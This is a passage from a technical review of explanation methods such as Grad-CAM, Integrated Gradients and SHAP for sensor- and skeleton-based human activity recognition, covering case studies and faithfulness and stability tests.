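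In *XCM*, Fauvel, Lin and colleagues (2020) avoid the stretching step by padding the ends of the window, which keeps the network's feature maps as long as the input. They tested it on artificial two-channel series of 100 time steps, in which a square pulse at steps 60 to 80 of one channel defined the positive class. In the example they show, Grad-CAM highlighted steps 63 to 76 for XCM, but the highlighting began only at step 68 for MTEX-CNN, an older network that shortens the series. Both networks classified all ten test series correctly. Full-length feature maps don't guarantee precise timing, though, because XCM's filters were themselves 20 steps wide and a footfall lacks the clean edges of a square pulse.

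### Why the map shows when but not which sensor

A standard one-dimensional filter covers every channel at once, multiplying the readings at each moment by its weights and adding up the products. If it weights two channels equally, readings of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same total as readings of 0.1 and 0.9. Later layers receive only the total, so nothing computed from their feature maps can recover how much each channel contributed.

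*dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) applies class activation mapping (CAM), the method that Grad-CAM extends, to six-channel recordings of racket sports. For a badminton smash and a badminton clear, CAM highlighted the same stretch of time in all six channels, so it was unclear what part of the gesture distinguished the two strokes. Grad-CAM has the same limitation when it uses the same kind of feature map. Copying one row of scores onto six channels may also lead people to think that all six mattered equally. A single coloured strip below the signals would avoid suggesting this.

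### Networks that keep channels apart

The simplest remedy is to slide each filter along one channel at a time. The feature map then has a row for each channel, so Grad-CAM can score each channel at each time. But these filters can't detect a pattern that spans channels, such as a forward jolt that coincides with a rotation. Boniol and colleagues found that a standard convolutional network was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a version that processed each channel separately.

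MTEX-CNN applies the two kinds of filter in sequence. As *ProtoTSNet* (2025) describes it, an early stage processes each channel separately and a later stage detects patterns over time. Grad-CAM produces a map of channel contributions from the early stage and a map of important moments from the later one. In Boniol and colleagues' tests, this network was about as accurate as the one with separate channels and still failed to identify features that depended on several channels together.

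XCM applies both kinds of filter directly to the raw window, in parallel branches. Across 30 public datasets, Fauvel and colleagues found that it ranked 2.3 on average among 11 classifiers, compared with 7.2 for MTEX-CNN, so keeping channels apart doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Its channel map still needs careful reading because it comes only from the branch with separate filters. The other branch handles patterns that span channels and produces only a map over time.

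Boniol and colleagues' own method, dCAM, keeps filters that cover all the channels but feeds the network several orderings of those channels at once. After training, the software shuffles the channels repeatedly, 100 times in the experiments, and records how the activation map changes. The wrist data probably mattered at 1.5 seconds if the activation there varies a lot as the wrist channel changes position, and probably didn't if the activation stays the same. The networks built this way were generally slightly more accurate than ordinary ones. However, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) reports that dCAM is not the best choice when one channel is enough to classify the data.

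All these designs require training a new network, which removes much of the appeal of a post-hoc method. If a watch already runs a standard network, a channel map from XCM would explain XCM's predictions, not the watch's.

### Which layer to use

Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer, and different layers give different maps. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last one because deep layers respond to more meaningful patterns than early layers do and still retain information about position, which fully connected layers lose. In their image examples, the highlighted region matched the object progressively less well at shallower layers.

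Similarly, in movement data, an early filter may respond to any sharp jolt, which can occur in walking, jumping or climbing stairs, while a deeper filter may respond to a sequence of jolts typical of stairs. A Grad-CAM map from an early layer has finer timing, but it may show where the signal changes sharply rather than what led to the label. If the network combines the sensor channels at the start, a map from an early layer can't separate them either.

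### Evidence against the activity

In the worked example, the sum for the first 0.64 seconds was −0.5, so this stretch counted against "climbing stairs". The finished map shows zero both there and for the last stretch, where neither filter responded, so a user can't tell evidence against the activity from no evidence.

Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these probably belong to other objects in a photograph. When they kept the negative values, the error rate for locating objects rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. This reason is weaker for a short sensor window because it usually contains only one activity. A negative stretch is more likely to be part of the same movement that resembles another activity, and a carer who doubts the label might want to know about it.

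Reversing the sign of the gradients restores this evidence to the map. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map becomes [0.5, 0, 0, 0]. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, but the map can't show what the model would have predicted without the highlighted stretch, because the software doesn't remove that stretch and run the model again.

Keeping the negative values in the main map creates a different problem if each map is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as Aquino and colleagues do. The sums [−0.5, 0.25, 1.5, 0] would become [0, 0.375, 1, 0.25]. The strongest evidence against the activity gets the colour for "unimportant", and the last stretch, which contributed nothing, looks mildly important. Rescaling also gives every map a peak of 1, however weak the evidence was.

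Even a correct map of positive evidence may not answer a user's question. If someone asks why the system chose "climbing stairs" over "walking", the rhythm of footfalls may have raised both raw scores and so stand out in both maps. Grad-CAM works with any output that has a gradient, so a developer could instead use the difference between the two scores to produce a map that highlights what favoured stairs over walking.

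### Recurrent networks

CAM works only if the network averages each feature map over time and passes the averages straight to the output layer. In such a network, the gradient is the same at every position in a map, so averaging it loses nothing and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor. Consistent with this, *From Movements to Metrics* (Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen, 2024) reports that the two methods ranked the joints identically for a skeleton model.

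A recurrent network such as an LSTM has no convolutional feature maps for Grad-CAM to use. Its running summary at two seconds contains information from everything before, so a high value there may reflect a jolt at half a second. Kundu and colleagues note that Grad-CAM still works on hybrids that put an LSTM after convolutional layers, because the software can take the feature maps from the last convolutional layer and pass the gradient back to them through the LSTM.

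An LSTM can treat the same pattern differently depending on when it occurs, which is a problem when Grad-CAM averages the gradients over time. Suppose a filter detects jolts. A jolt late in the window, when the person meets the chair, raises the score for "sitting down", and an early one lowers it. The gradients at four positions might be [−0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6]. Their average is zero, so Grad-CAM gives this feature map zero weight, although the score was sensitive to it at every position. Fully connected layers can cause the same problem because they can also weight each position differently.

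Selvaraju and colleagues explained a captioning model that contained an LSTM, but that LSTM processed the words of the caption, while the heat map covered regions of a picture. In sensor data, the heat map covers the same time axis that the LSTM processes. One partial remedy is to add information about time to the feature maps. The network in *TSEM* (2022) multiplies its convolutional feature maps by time weights from another branch before the explanation is extracted, but this again requires training a new model.

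### Body-joint graphs

*Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2018) represents skeleton data as a graph because they have no rectangular grid for a filter to slide across. Each joint in each video frame is a node, and links connect neighbouring joints within a frame and the same joint across successive frames. A graph convolutional layer updates each joint's values using those of the joints linked to it.

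Grad-CAM needs little change to work on skeleton data. The software averages the gradient over all joints and frames to get each feature map's weight, and the weighted sum of the maps gives a score for every joint in every frame. In *Constructing Stronger and Faster Baselines for Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2021), maps made with the related CAM method highlighted the left arm for drinking water and the left leg for kicking. They highlighted no joints in the first two frames of the kick.

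However, the joint that Grad-CAM highlights is not necessarily the source of the information. *Towards a geometric understanding of Spatio Temporal Graph Convolution Networks* (Das, Shekkizhar and Ortega, 2023) describes a skeleton of 25 joints in which the two most distant joints are ten links apart. Each layer passes information along one link, so after ten layers a score on the knee can reflect movement of the hand. The paper extended Grad-CAM to every layer of such a network and found that early layers captured general human motion, while only later layers separated one action from another. The layers with the most useful information about the action have therefore also mixed information from different joints the most.

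The Grad-CAM map depends on the layer's type as well as its depth. *Choose Your Explanation*, which also measures agreement between maps from different layers, used two skeleton models with different attention layers. The attention layer in the everyday-activity model emphasised particular joints. The one in the cerebral palsy model emphasised whole frames, so its map highlighted every joint at important moments. A clinician could use that map to find those moments, but not to identify the affected limb.

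Grad-CAM also loses detail about what a joint was doing. The models in *Choose Your Explanation* receive position, velocity, acceleration and bone data in separate branches, which later merge. A Grad-CAM map taken after that point gives the knee one score, while SHAP gives separate scores for the knee's position and acceleration. Grad-CAM is faster, however, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. On the cerebral palsy data, it took 0.35 hours for one layer, while SHAP took 3.25 hours with only 20 background samples.

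### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients also uses gradients, but it scores individual readings. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of reading $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + s(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,ds$$

where $f$ is the model's output for the activity, $x$ is the real window and $x'$ is a baseline window that stands for the absence of a signal. The software changes the baseline into the real window in small steps as $s$ goes from 0 to 1. It averages the gradient for each reading along the way, then multiplies the average by the reading's distance from its baseline value. This usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

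The intermediate steps matter because a model's output can level off. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a reading goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a reading of 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only that gradient assigns the reading no importance. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2, which gives 0.5, and multiplies it by the reading of 2 to get 1, the full change in output. Grad-CAM computes gradients only at the real window, so it can miss such effects.

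For the six-channel window, Integrated Gradients returns 768 scores that add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the real window and the baseline. Grad-CAM's values generally do not add up to this difference. Integrated Gradients also gives each channel its own scores, even when the network mixes the channels in its first layer, and it works on an LSTM because it needs only gradients with respect to the input.

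However, someone has to choose a baseline. Kundu and colleagues mention a zero signal and the mean activity, but these cause the same problems as zero and average backgrounds do in SHAP.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because only that input limits the output along the path. Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Mathematical results single out Integrated Gradients as the only method with certain desirable properties, but Sarpong and Commey point out that these results fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

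## Case studies: what the explanations have revealed about trained models

In a case study, researchers train a model, compute explanations for it and interpret the results themselves. SHAP is a common choice for wearable data. *Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics*, a systematic review, found that 15 of 25 studies used methods that, like SHAP, work with any model.

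### Choosing sensors for farm work

In *Explainable AI-Enhanced Human Activity Recognition for Human–Robot Collaboration in Agriculture*, Benos, Tsaopoulos and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot vehicle to recognise what farm workers were doing as they loaded crates onto it. On a farm in central Greece, 20 volunteers wore five inertial sensors, at the chest, the base of the neck, the lower back and both wrists. Each volunteer stood still, walked 3.5 metres to a crate, bent down, lifted it, carried it back and placed it on the vehicle. They did this three times with an empty crate and three times with one loaded to a fifth of their body weight. The model had to distinguish ten activities, with lifting an empty crate and lifting a loaded one counted separately.

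Each device contained an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, which measures the surrounding magnetic field and can act as a compass. Each sensor had three axes, so the five devices produced 45 channels. The team chose XGBoost mainly because it works with the fast Tree SHAP method. The model was 93 per cent accurate, and most of its mistakes came from confusing empty crates with full ones.

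The three channels with the highest average SHAP values were the y-axes of the magnetometers at the lower back, neck and chest. Magnetometers supplied 12 of the top 20 channels, and wrist gyroscopes came last. Benos and colleagues concluded that torso sensors are critical and that wrist sensors add useful information, especially about the load. A designer limited to three devices would therefore start with the torso.

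They say the magnetometers were important because these sensors are sensitive to posture. But the volunteers always walked out empty-handed and came back with the crate, so compass direction alone might have separated the two kinds of walking. The gyroscope results make this more likely. The y-axis gyroscopes at the chest and neck ranked high for bending, which suggests that the y-axis ran left to right across the body. Bending forward hardly changes the magnetic field along that axis, while turning round can reverse it. A model that had learned walking direction would fail when a worker carried a crate the other way.

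The SHAP ranking can't show whether the model relied on posture or direction, because either could put the same channels at the top. Reversing the course for some volunteers would be a better test. *Fusion of Smartphone Motion Sensors for Physical Activity Recognition* gives another reason for caution. The researchers recognised walking and jogging better from magnetometer data when they replaced features that shift with direction, such as the mean, with less sensitive ones, such as the variance.

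### Testing a ranking by removing sensors

In *Effective Sensor Selection for Human Activity Recognition via Shapley Value*, Borella, Cakmakci and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model does with fewer sensors, which Benos and colleagues did not do. They used a public dataset of 18 people who wore inertial sensors on both thighs, shins and feet, and a muscle-activity sensor on each thigh. They ranked the eight sensors by the highest SHAP value among each one's channels and compared accuracy with different subsets.

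The three devices ranked highest by SHAP, on the two shins and the left thigh, gave an accuracy of 0.817, compared with 0.847 for all eight devices and 0.635 for the bottom three. Choosing by SHAP also beat the average of ten random rankings, most clearly when keeping only one or two devices. This is decent evidence that SHAP can help choose hardware, although the gap between the top and bottom three exaggerates its value. The bottom three included both muscle sensors, which have one channel each, so that model received 8 channels and the top-three model received 18.

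With three devices, overall accuracy fell only slightly, but the share of "going down" readings that the model recognised fell from 89 to 78 per cent, which would matter in a system meant to monitor someone on stairs. Borella and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking ignores correlations between sensors. If the two shins provide much the same information, one shin and one foot might work better than both shins.

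*Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR*, a preprint posted in January 2026, found a case in which attribution rankings differed sharply from the results of removing sensors. It used MHEALTH, a dataset of ten people performing 12 activities with sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. The researchers divided the 23 channels into eight sensor groups and trained an LSTM-based network on ten-second windows from eight people. Its accuracy on the other two people was 0.982.

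They then set each group's readings to zero in turn, without retraining the network, and measured accuracy again. Separately, they ranked the groups with Integrated Gradients.

| Sensor group | Accuracy without it | Share of Integrated Gradients total |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle magnetometer | 0.511 | 1.4% |
| Wrist accelerometer | 0.824 | 48.6% |
| Ankle accelerometer | 0.830 | 18.2% |
| Wrist magnetometer | 0.877 | 1.1% |
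| Chest accelerometer | 0.881 | 22.2% |
| Wrist gyroscope | 0.945 | 3.6% |
| Chest heart-signal electrodes | 0.982 | 0.6% |
| Ankle gyroscope | 0.984 | 4.3% |

Removing the ankle magnetometer nearly halved the network's accuracy, yet Integrated Gradients ranked it sixth of eight. A Shapley ranking also put the accelerometers first and the magnetometers near the bottom. The preprint suggests that the ankle magnetometer acts as a gate, contributing little to a typical prediction even though the network can't classify activities properly without it.

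Sampling may be a simpler explanation. The removal test used all 1,351 test windows, while the Integrated Gradients ranking used 16, little more than one per activity, and the Shapley ranking used 32. The ankle magnetometer did stand out for jogging and running in separate maps for each activity. The researchers averaged the absolute values of the scores, which could also have favoured accelerometers. Readings that alternately scored +0.01 and −0.01 would count fully towards a sensor's importance even though their effects cancelled out.

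The preprint overstates how strongly the agreement between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values shows that the rankings reflect the model's real behaviour. Both rankings missed the ankle magnetometer, the sensor whose removal hurt performance most. However, the sensor was removed by setting its readings to zero, which has the same weakness as a zero background in SHAP, and a network retrained without that sensor might perform adequately.

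This affects the preprint's hardware advice. The preprint proposes wrist and ankle accelerometers as a minimal set for general use, and recommends keeping the ankle magnetometer where missing a jog or a run would be dangerous. But no network in the preprint was trained or tested with only the two accelerometers. A designer who followed the attribution ranking and removed the magnetometer from the existing network would cut its accuracy by about half.

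### Recognising the person instead of the activity

In an earlier study, Aquino and colleagues used Grad-CAM to investigate whether a network had learned how particular people move. Their data came from 30 people who carried a phone in a trouser pocket during nine everyday activities and eight kinds of fall. When they split the windows at random, so that the same people appeared in the training and test data, their better network reached an accuracy of 0.978. When they trained it on 21 people and tested it on the other nine, its accuracy was 0.755.

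*A Quantitative Comparison of Overlapping and Non-Overlapping Sliding Windows* gives two reasons why random splits are misleading. Windows from one person resemble each other more than they resemble windows from other people, and windows recorded close together in time are even more similar. A network can therefore do well on a random split by matching a test window to the same person's training data.

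To check whether this had happened, Aquino and colleagues trained 17 more networks, one per activity, to identify the person instead of the activity. These networks were 93.7 per cent accurate on average, and the one for walking identified every individual. Among the nine everyday activities, the ones that made people easier to identify also tended to be easier to recognise under the random split, with a correlation of 0.775. Including the falls lowered the correlation to 0.504.

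Aquino and colleagues then compared the three networks' Grad-CAM maps for walking. The network tested on new people relied on short stretches of signal around key events such as steps. The network trained on a random split relied on longer stretches, and the person-identification network relied on the longest. The team inferred that the signal between key events contains patterns specific to each person, and that the random-split network had partly learned them.

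The accuracy gap supports this account more strongly than the maps do. A wide highlighted area can have other causes. The authors recognise this in the case of running, where steps come too quickly for a map with only 19 positions across three seconds to separate them. The correlation may also have another explanation. There were 1,738 windows of walking but only 153 of standing up from a chair, and more data would make both the person and the activity easier to recognise.

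Grad-CAM was more convincing when it exposed faulty data. The team's second network focused on sudden jumps in the signal when classifying sitting down, lying down and two kinds of standing up. In one window, the y-axis went from −10 to 1.3 and the z-axis from 2.8 to −9.2 within 0.02 seconds, which is too fast for a person getting out of a chair. The team suspected a sensor fault, a problem in the recording app or two recordings joined by mistake.

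A network could use these jumps as a shortcut, identifying the affected activities without learning the movements. The better network's results are consistent with this. It recognised only 44 per cent of sitting-down windows from new people, 54 percentage points fewer than under the random split, and mistook 37 per cent for going downstairs. The heat map showed specialists where to look, and anyone who could read the signal could then confirm the fault. The team did not repair the jumps and retrain, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy the jumps caused.

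*How Validation Methodology Influences Human Activity Recognition Mobile Systems* similarly used SHAP to compare tree-based models of the UCI smartphone data under two ways of splitting it, one of which put windows from the same people in both the training and test sets. For walking, up to half of the ten most important features differed between the two splits. The paper concludes that a model trained on a person's data relies on features that suit that person. But many of the 561 features are closely related, so one can replace another with little effect on the model's predictions. To support its conclusion, the study would need to show how much the top ten differs between two models trained in the same way.

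### A knee brace for rehabilitation

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using Auxetic cTPU Knee-Worn Sensors*, Elkhouly, Asghar and Raj (2026) used a single sensor that a clinician could describe in ordinary words. They printed a strip of flexible, conductive plastic, whose electrical resistance changes as it bends with the knee, and fixed it to a knee brace. One participant stood, sat, walked and ran, producing 75 movement cycles. The team computed 30 summary features per cycle and trained two tree-based models. A random forest classified every cycle correctly in cross-validation, and XGBoost classified 97.33 per cent correctly.

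According to SHAP, both models relied most consistently on the signal's power spectral density (how its energy is spread across frequencies) and its main frequency. Frequency features mattered most for walking and running, while the average signal level separated sitting from standing. This makes physical sense, because walking and running have different rhythms, and the knee is bent when sitting and nearly straight when standing. A physiotherapist could probably understand "how fast the knee moves" and "how far it is bent" more easily than a score for one axis of a gyroscope.

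However, the average signal level may also depend on how tightly the brace fits, so a model could learn the fit of one brace on one leg. Elkhouly and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that using one participant avoided the effects of differences in gait, anatomy and brace fit. A rehabilitation device would face those differences. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform on patients, and SHAP can't replace data from more participants.

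Which sensors prove useful also depends on the task. The review *Seamless Human–Computer Interaction Enabled by Wearable Biointerfaces and Intelligent Systems* describes how Coser and colleagues used SHAP on models that recognise terrain for a leg exoskeleton. The foot sensor was decisive and the torso sensor contributed very little, whereas the farm study might suggest the opposite. Both results are plausible, but neither gives a general rule about where to put sensors.

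Clinicians may also want explanations in different units. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues point out that rehabilitation specialists think in terms of muscle groups and joint segments, while explanations built from separate channels tend to be scattered and make little biomechanical sense. The knee brace avoids this problem because it has only one channel, at one joint.

### Examples chosen by the researchers

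In most of these studies, the researchers judged an explanation by whether it fitted what they knew about movement. This test of plausibility is easy to pass because researchers can find a biomechanical reason for almost any result. When wrist acceleration ranked high for standing still, Benos and colleagues suggested that it helps to separate standing from activities with similar postures but different arm movements. The same group had found no clear patterns in the wrist data in earlier work, and they attributed the change to the new distinction between full and empty crates. They did not test either explanation, though either could be right.

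A sensible explanation can also accompany a flawed experiment. Navakauskas and Dumpis (2025), in *Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation, a related attribution method, to networks that recognised sit-ups, walking and climbing stairs. The y-axis of the gyroscope was consistently the most informative channel, and the best network was 98.76 per cent accurate. But they had rescaled the data separately for each activity, using that activity's mean and spread, which a working system couldn't do without already knowing the activity. A reader couldn't detect this problem from a ranking of channels.

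The choice of examples also matters. Aquino and colleagues showed maps for selected windows and, in most of their comparisons, coloured only scores above 0.7, which makes the main regions clearer but hides weaker evidence. *Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR* averaged up to 32 windows for each activity, which reduces noise, but it used only correctly classified windows, so its maps show nothing about the network's errors.

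Some patterns in the maps come from the network's design. In the same preprint, attribution rose in the last five to ten time steps for nearly every activity. The researchers recognised this as an effect of the LSTM, whose final state depends most directly on the latest input. Someone who didn't know this could easily conclude that the end of the movement was what distinguished the activity.

None of these studies asked people outside the research team to interpret the explanations. The outputs were mostly bar charts with labels such as "my_lumbar region", meaning the y-axis of the lower-back magnetometer, or grids with 23 rows of sensor channels. The preprint suggests that software could turn its results into summaries for clinicians, such as "classification relied primarily on ankle accelerations during the push-off phase". A summary like this would be much easier to read, but the researchers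 didn't test whether clinicians would understand it or it would help them notice a wrong label.

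## Computational tests: do the explanations match what the model does?

In the case studies, researchers judged explanations mostly by whether they made sense. Computational tests instead check faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model does. Software changes the data that the explanation marks as important and measures what happens to the prediction. A score for how well an explanation fits common sense does not test faithfulness. Kundu and colleagues report that visual inspection of explanations remains common in activity recognition and that the field needs standard evaluation protocols.

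### A perturbation test, step by step

Suppose a model gives a window a probability of 0.90 for "walking", and SHAP has scored eight segments of that window. A perturbation test then runs as follows:

1. Rank the segments from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top segment with neutral values, such as zeros, an average or random noise.
3. Run the model again and record the new probability of "walking".
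4. Replace the next segment as well, and continue until, for example, half the window is gone.
5. Repeat the process in a random order, and again starting with the least important segment.

Invented results for this window might look like this:

| Segments replaced | Most important first | Random order | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
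| 3 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

The other two orders are needed because damaging any part of a window tends to lower the model's confidence. A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing that random damage lowers it only to 0.52.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, summarise such results with a degradation score:

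$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(p_i^{\text{least}} - p_i^{\text{most}}\bigr)$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps, and the two terms in brackets are the probabilities after $i$ replacements in each order. The differences in the table are 0.19, 0.42, 0.51 and 0.48, so the score is 0.40. The score can range from −1 to 1. A score near zero means the ranking is no better than its reverse, and a negative score means the data ranked as unimportant mattered more.

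Researchers can also measure accuracy over a whole test set instead of the probability for one window. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) does this with a fixed classifier and a ranking computed only once. It specifies three possible replacements (zeros, uniform values and the average from the training data) and uses random and reversed rankings as controls.

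The test uses only the order of the scores, so the result would be the same whether SHAP gave the top segment 0.50 or 0.05, as long as that segment still ranked first.

### SHAP and Grad-CAM on body-joint data

*Choose Your Explanation* (*Applied Intelligence*, November 2025) tests SHAP and Grad-CAM in this way on the same two models. One model recognised everyday actions in NTU RGB+D 60, which contains 56,880 recordings of 60 actions. The other screened videos of 557 infants at medical risk, aged 9 to 18 weeks, for signs of cerebral palsy. Both models took the positions of body joints as input, so the results are not evidence about accelerometers or other wearable sensors.

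*Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP* (Tempel, 2024) found that changing the graph networks' learned weights for joints ranked high by SHAP affected performance more than changing those for randomly chosen joints. These weights control how strongly each joint's information counts when the network combines it with that of neighbouring joints. Changing the weights rather than the recorded movement avoids impossible poses, but the altered network is no longer quite the one that made the original prediction.

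For the everyday actions, *Choose Your Explanation* tested three classes and disturbed up to ten joints. Both methods beat choosing joints at random. Disturbing Grad-CAM's top joints reduced accuracy more than disturbing SHAP's in all three classes. SHAP did as well or better for the first few joints, but the drop in accuracy then levelled off, after about six joints for picking something up and four for putting on a shoe. When the test disturbed the joints each method ranked as unimportant, SHAP did better for picking something up and slightly worse for the other two actions.

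On the infant data, disturbing SHAP's top-ranked joints steadily reduced the model's ability to separate infants with and without cerebral palsy. Grad-CAM's results depended on which layer the scores came from. With scores from a late convolutional layer, the model's performance fell sharply after four joints were disturbed. With scores from the attention layer, which picks out whole frames instead of particular joints, the results were erratic.

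The researchers say the test may favour Grad-CAM, which could explain part of its lead on the everyday actions. The test makes its changes at the body joints, where Grad-CAM also takes its gradients, whereas SHAP's scores describe the joints' input data and depend on the choice of background data. The researchers also averaged all scores over the whole recording, which could hide a joint that mattered only briefly.

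SHAP and Grad-CAM both beat random choice but ranked the joints differently. In one frame of someone picking something up, SHAP scored the head and shoulders highest, while Grad-CAM highlighted the left limbs. They agreed more on the infant data. For one infant with cerebral palsy, SHAP and Grad-CAM at the attention layer both ranked the two knees highest, but Grad-CAM at the convolutional layer gave a different order.

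The researchers then compared Grad-CAM maps from 16 other layers or combinations of layers with the map from the last attention layer. They used rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Across both datasets, the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.24. The highest was for the convolutional layer just mentioned, on the everyday actions, where maps from both that layer and the attention layer had beaten random choice. Two maps can therefore both beat random choice but barely agree, so a description of a Grad-CAM explanation is incomplete unless it names the layer used.

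Grad-CAM's speed advantage was even larger here than on the infant data. For one class of everyday actions, Grad-CAM took 0.06 hours, while one SHAP run took 3.22 hours. SHAP needed five such runs to cover all its background samples, or about 16 hours at that rate. Speed matters when a system has to explain an alert immediately, but SHAP can also be fast enough with a smaller network. In a fall-detection study discussed below, SHAP took 12 to 20 milliseconds per recording.

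### When the disturbed signal is unrealistic

Like SHAP, these tests can create impossible movements. If the software replaces the middle of a walking window with zeros, the model may become less confident because it relied on the missing steps, or because it has never seen a signal like this. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw of methods that work by changing the input. A SHAP explanation can even score well on an unrealistic test because it describes how the model reacts to unrealistic data.

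When Pellano and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the related CAM method, they tried to keep the movement realistic. They shifted selected joints by 2.5 centimetres, which is within the camera's normal tracking error of 1 to 7 centimetres, and moved each joint by the same amount in every frame so that it didn't jitter. They tested "jump up", which the model recognised in 275 of 276 recordings, and "writing", which it recognised in 174 of 272.

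The results were poor for both methods. For the writing activity, shifting the joints that CAM and Grad-CAM ranked highest changed the prediction by a score of 2.08, compared with 2.19 for randomly ranked joints. The margins of error were about 0.4, so there was no clear difference. For jumping, the score was 0.002 for CAM, Grad-CAM and random ranking alike. Larger shifts didn't improve the results. At an unrealistic 80 centimetres, random joints changed the jumping prediction more than twice as much as the highlighted ones (5.47 versus 2.28). The methods were better than random at identifying joints that were unimportant for writing.

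Pellano and colleagues conclude that the faithfulness test may be unreliable for this model, because its output hardly changes after a small shift. That is plausible for the 2.5-centimetre results, since the test can't rank explanations if the shifts don't affect the prediction. But the maps may also have been unfaithful. It would be a mistake to trust the test when an explanation passes but blame it when one fails, without independent evidence that the test doesn't work.

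A later study, *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection* (Pellano, Strümke and colleagues, 2025), made changes that are meaningful as movements. It slowed down, sped up, narrowed or widened infants' movements while keeping bone lengths the same and moving connected joints together. An ensemble of 70 networks made the predictions, and the test used 493 five-second windows with a very high predicted risk and 493 with a very low one.

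In the high-risk windows, both CAM and Grad-CAM marked the head, neck or shoulders as important. Changing the speed of these joints barely affected the median risk of about 0.89. Speeding up the rest of the body, which the methods marked as unimportant, reduced it to between 0.15 and 0.36 in the CAM test and below about 0.20 in the Grad-CAM test. In the low-risk windows, CAM did better. Slowing the joints it marked as important, the arms and right leg, raised the risk from 0.02 to 0.20, while slowing the others raised it only to 0.05. Slowing the joints Grad-CAM marked as important raised the risk to 0.09, and slowing the others raised it to 0.12.

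The high-risk result is weaker evidence against the explanations than it appears, because one group of joints covered only the top of the body and the other covered nearly everything else, including all the limbs. A fairer test would compare the highlighted joints with random groups of the same size. The researchers also acknowledge that the head may have mattered for reasons that a change of speed doesn't capture. Even so, a map with a red head might lead clinicians to examine head movements when a change in the limbs would alter the prediction far more.

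These findings also make Grad-CAM's success on the infant data in *Choose Your Explanation* less reassuring. Both studies used recordings from the same 557 infants, though with different models. Grad-CAM passed tests that changed connections inside the network, but in the high-risk windows it failed tests that changed the recorded movement. Clinicians are more likely to care about the movement than about the network's connections.

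Another approach is to train a new model, the evaluator, on only the data that an explanation ranks highest. *AnchorMoE* (2026) keeps the top 20 per cent of time steps, masks the rest, and measures the evaluator's accuracy. Masked signals resemble the data this evaluator was trained on, so they are not unfamiliar input. However, high accuracy shows only that the selected steps contain information about the class, and the original model may have used something else. If ankle and wrist data both reveal walking, an explanation that highlights the wrist could pass even though the original model used only the ankle.

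*GRAIL* (2026) scores each explanation method twice, once with a neutral but unrealistic replacement and once with a regenerated stretch of signal that resembles real data. This is sensible because if a method does well with only one replacement, its score may depend on how the software removed the evidence.

### Stability

Stability tests make a small change to the input and measure how much the explanation changes. If a sensor shifts slightly on someone's wrist and the label stays the same, the heat map shouldn't suddenly highlight a different part of the movement. Pellano and colleagues' earlier study used several versions of this test. One compares the relative change in the explanation with the relative change in the input:

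$$\text{Relative input stability} = \max_{X'} \frac{\lVert (e_X - e_{X'})/e_X \rVert}{\lVert (X - X')/X \rVert}$$

Here $X$ is the original recording, $X'$ is a slightly altered version with the same predicted activity, and $e_X$ and $e_{X'}$ are their explanations. If the input changes by 1 per cent and the explanation by 5 per cent, the ratio is 5. Lower values are better, and the maximum is the worst case among the altered versions.

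CAM and Grad-CAM did much better on stability than on faithfulness. With shifts of 2.5 centimetres, both scored about 174 for writing, compared with 1,228 for random maps (lower is more stable). For jumping, they scored 39, compared with 1,233 for random maps. But random maps are easy to beat because they change from one input to the next. A map that highlighted the left knee in every recording would be perfectly stable, but it would give the user no information.

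When activity recognition windows overlap by half, most readings appear in two windows and receive two explanations. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) placed the same stretch of data at the top, middle or bottom of a longer window filled out with noise and checked whether its readings kept the same order of importance. The study covered Integrated Gradients and two methods that alter the input, but not SHAP or Grad-CAM.

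Consistency depended heavily on the network. On a power-demand dataset, the average agreement between Integrated Gradients rankings was 0.85 for an LSTM, 0.06 for a convolutional network and 0.03 for a transformer, where 1 means the same order. The LSTM may have scored high because its maps tended to give more weight to the latest time steps, and a map that always rises towards the end gives the same order wherever the data sit in the window. For the other two networks, someone watching a live display could see the colours over one movement change as the window moved on.

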